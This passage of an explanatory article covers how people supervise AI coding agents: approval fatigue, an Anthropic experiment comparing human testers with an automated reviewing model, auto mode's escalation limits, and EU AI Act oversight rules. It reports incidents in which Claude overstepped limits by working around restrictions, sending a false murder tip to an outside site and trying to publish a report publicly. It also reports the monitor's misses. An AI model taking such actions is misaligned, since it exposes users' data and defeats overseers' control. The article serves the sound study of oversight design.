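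Although these incidents were selected, and so don't show how often Claude works around a restriction, they show the weakness of a list of forbidden actions. Nobody writing the test's instructions had thought of a false murder tip, but a harness that paused before sending anything to an outside website would have stopped it. The equivalent for the refund agent is a harness that pauses before any payment or message, whether or not the agent asks it to.

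### How people supervise agents

Requiring approval before every action is the most cautious arrangement, and it was Claude Code's original default. Users relied on it less as they gained experience. In Anthropic's study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of Claude's turns among people with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

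Anthropic suggests that new users check each action before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That fits both trends, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more corrections. The study covered mostly programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works, but a shop can't test a refund decision that way.

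Approvals also become less useful as people get used to them and stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. Users accepted 93% of requests according to Anthropic's first account of auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 account. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

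Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through, Anthropic changed the text of one approval request to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user.

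| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Using the earlier figures of $6 per review and $200 per loss, and assuming reviewers never reject a good action, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad actions should see only cases with more than a 22% chance of error. If the reviewer catches only 5%, that threshold rises to 60%.

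Having a person check the commands that auto mode allows would also have added little. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (5%), compared with 15% of those it caught. Auto mode and a person together would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. As with pairs of language models, the second check tended to miss the same cases as the first.

The testers' results probably understate what people do on their own projects, because the testers had nothing at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its data from real use also favor auto mode, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had already flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups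 may have had different habits and tasks, and a model graded the harm.

Simon Willison, a programmer who doesn't work for Anthropic, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is compatible with the testers' poor results if reviewers see only a few important requests and have the time and evidence to judge them.

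### When auto mode returns control to a person

Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic describes three levels of checking. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead immediately, and the user can inspect and reverse them later. The reviewing model checks everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

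The review has two stages. A quick yes-or-no check blocks anything doubtful, and the model then reasons at length about only the blocked actions. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes, adding the second stage raised the share let through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

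In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a customer of the refund shop who writes "please sort this out" hasn't authorised the agent to cancel the rest of her order.

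When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and either looks for a safer method or asks the user. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this fallback and asked the user what to do.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. If there is no user to ask because another program started the run, Claude Code ends the process.

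These limits allow for occasional false alarms. At a rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, so stopping at the first block would needlessly end many long runs. If wrong blocks were independent, 20 of them would take about 5,000 actions on average, and the chance that any three given actions were all wrongly blocked would be about one in 16 million. A session that reaches either limit therefore probably has a persistent problem. The agent may be pursuing something it shouldn't, or the reviewing model may be repeatedly blocking the same harmless action.

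A person then has to work out which it is, possibly after hours of paying no attention. Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has to watch for rare faults, which people do badly for long periods, and take over when conditions are abnormal. By then their skills may have faded from lack of practice, and they need time to understand the plant's current state. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

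Claude Code's users are in a similar position when control returns to them. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show how well they would do, because its testers had been approving requests throughout the session. A person who has seen no requests for hours may read the first one more carefully, or may have lost track of what the agent is doing. A summary of the agent's steps and blocked actions would help them catch up.

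The refund shop can keep its reviewers in practice by having them handle some ordinary requests from start to finish. It can also measure their attention with Anthropic's method, by occasionally adding a request with a known mistake and making sure that approving it has no effect. If reviewers catch 30 out of 30, the shop can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten. If they miss many, it should send them fewer cases or improve the evidence they see, because lowering the threshold would only give them more requests to approve.

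### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require logging and human oversight for *high-risk* systems. These include AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, and AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but an ordinary refund agent probably would not.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, these logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and help companies monitor it once it is in use. Under Article 19, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, providers must keep the logs for at least six months unless other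 laws set a different period. Neither article specifies a log format such as OpenTelemetry's. A company that keeps only a random tenth of its traces would need to make sure its remaining logs still serve the purposes set out in Article 12.

Article 14 covers human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* is one of several works that summarise it.

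According to this 2025 paper, the people in charge should understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and be able to override it. They should also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Under the full text, reproduced by activemind.legal, they must be able to use a button or similar procedure to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state".

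Stopping an agent in a safe state takes some planning. If someone stops the refund run just after step 8, the money has gone but the order still appears unrefunded, so a colleague could pay the customer again. The stop procedure should either finish updating the order or warn staff that the records don't match. Article 14 also mentions the ability to reverse an output, but that is of little use once the agent has sent an email, so the person needs a chance to intervene before the email goes out.

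Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Anthropic argues against rules that require approval of every action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic would benefit commercially if there were no such rules, but its experiment with testers supports its argument.

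Awareness of automation bias is harder to enforce than a stop button. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it. For example, the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% as requests accumulated, and a warning in the manual wouldn't remove the cause of that decline.

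None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules this year, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards, which companies can follow to show they comply. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
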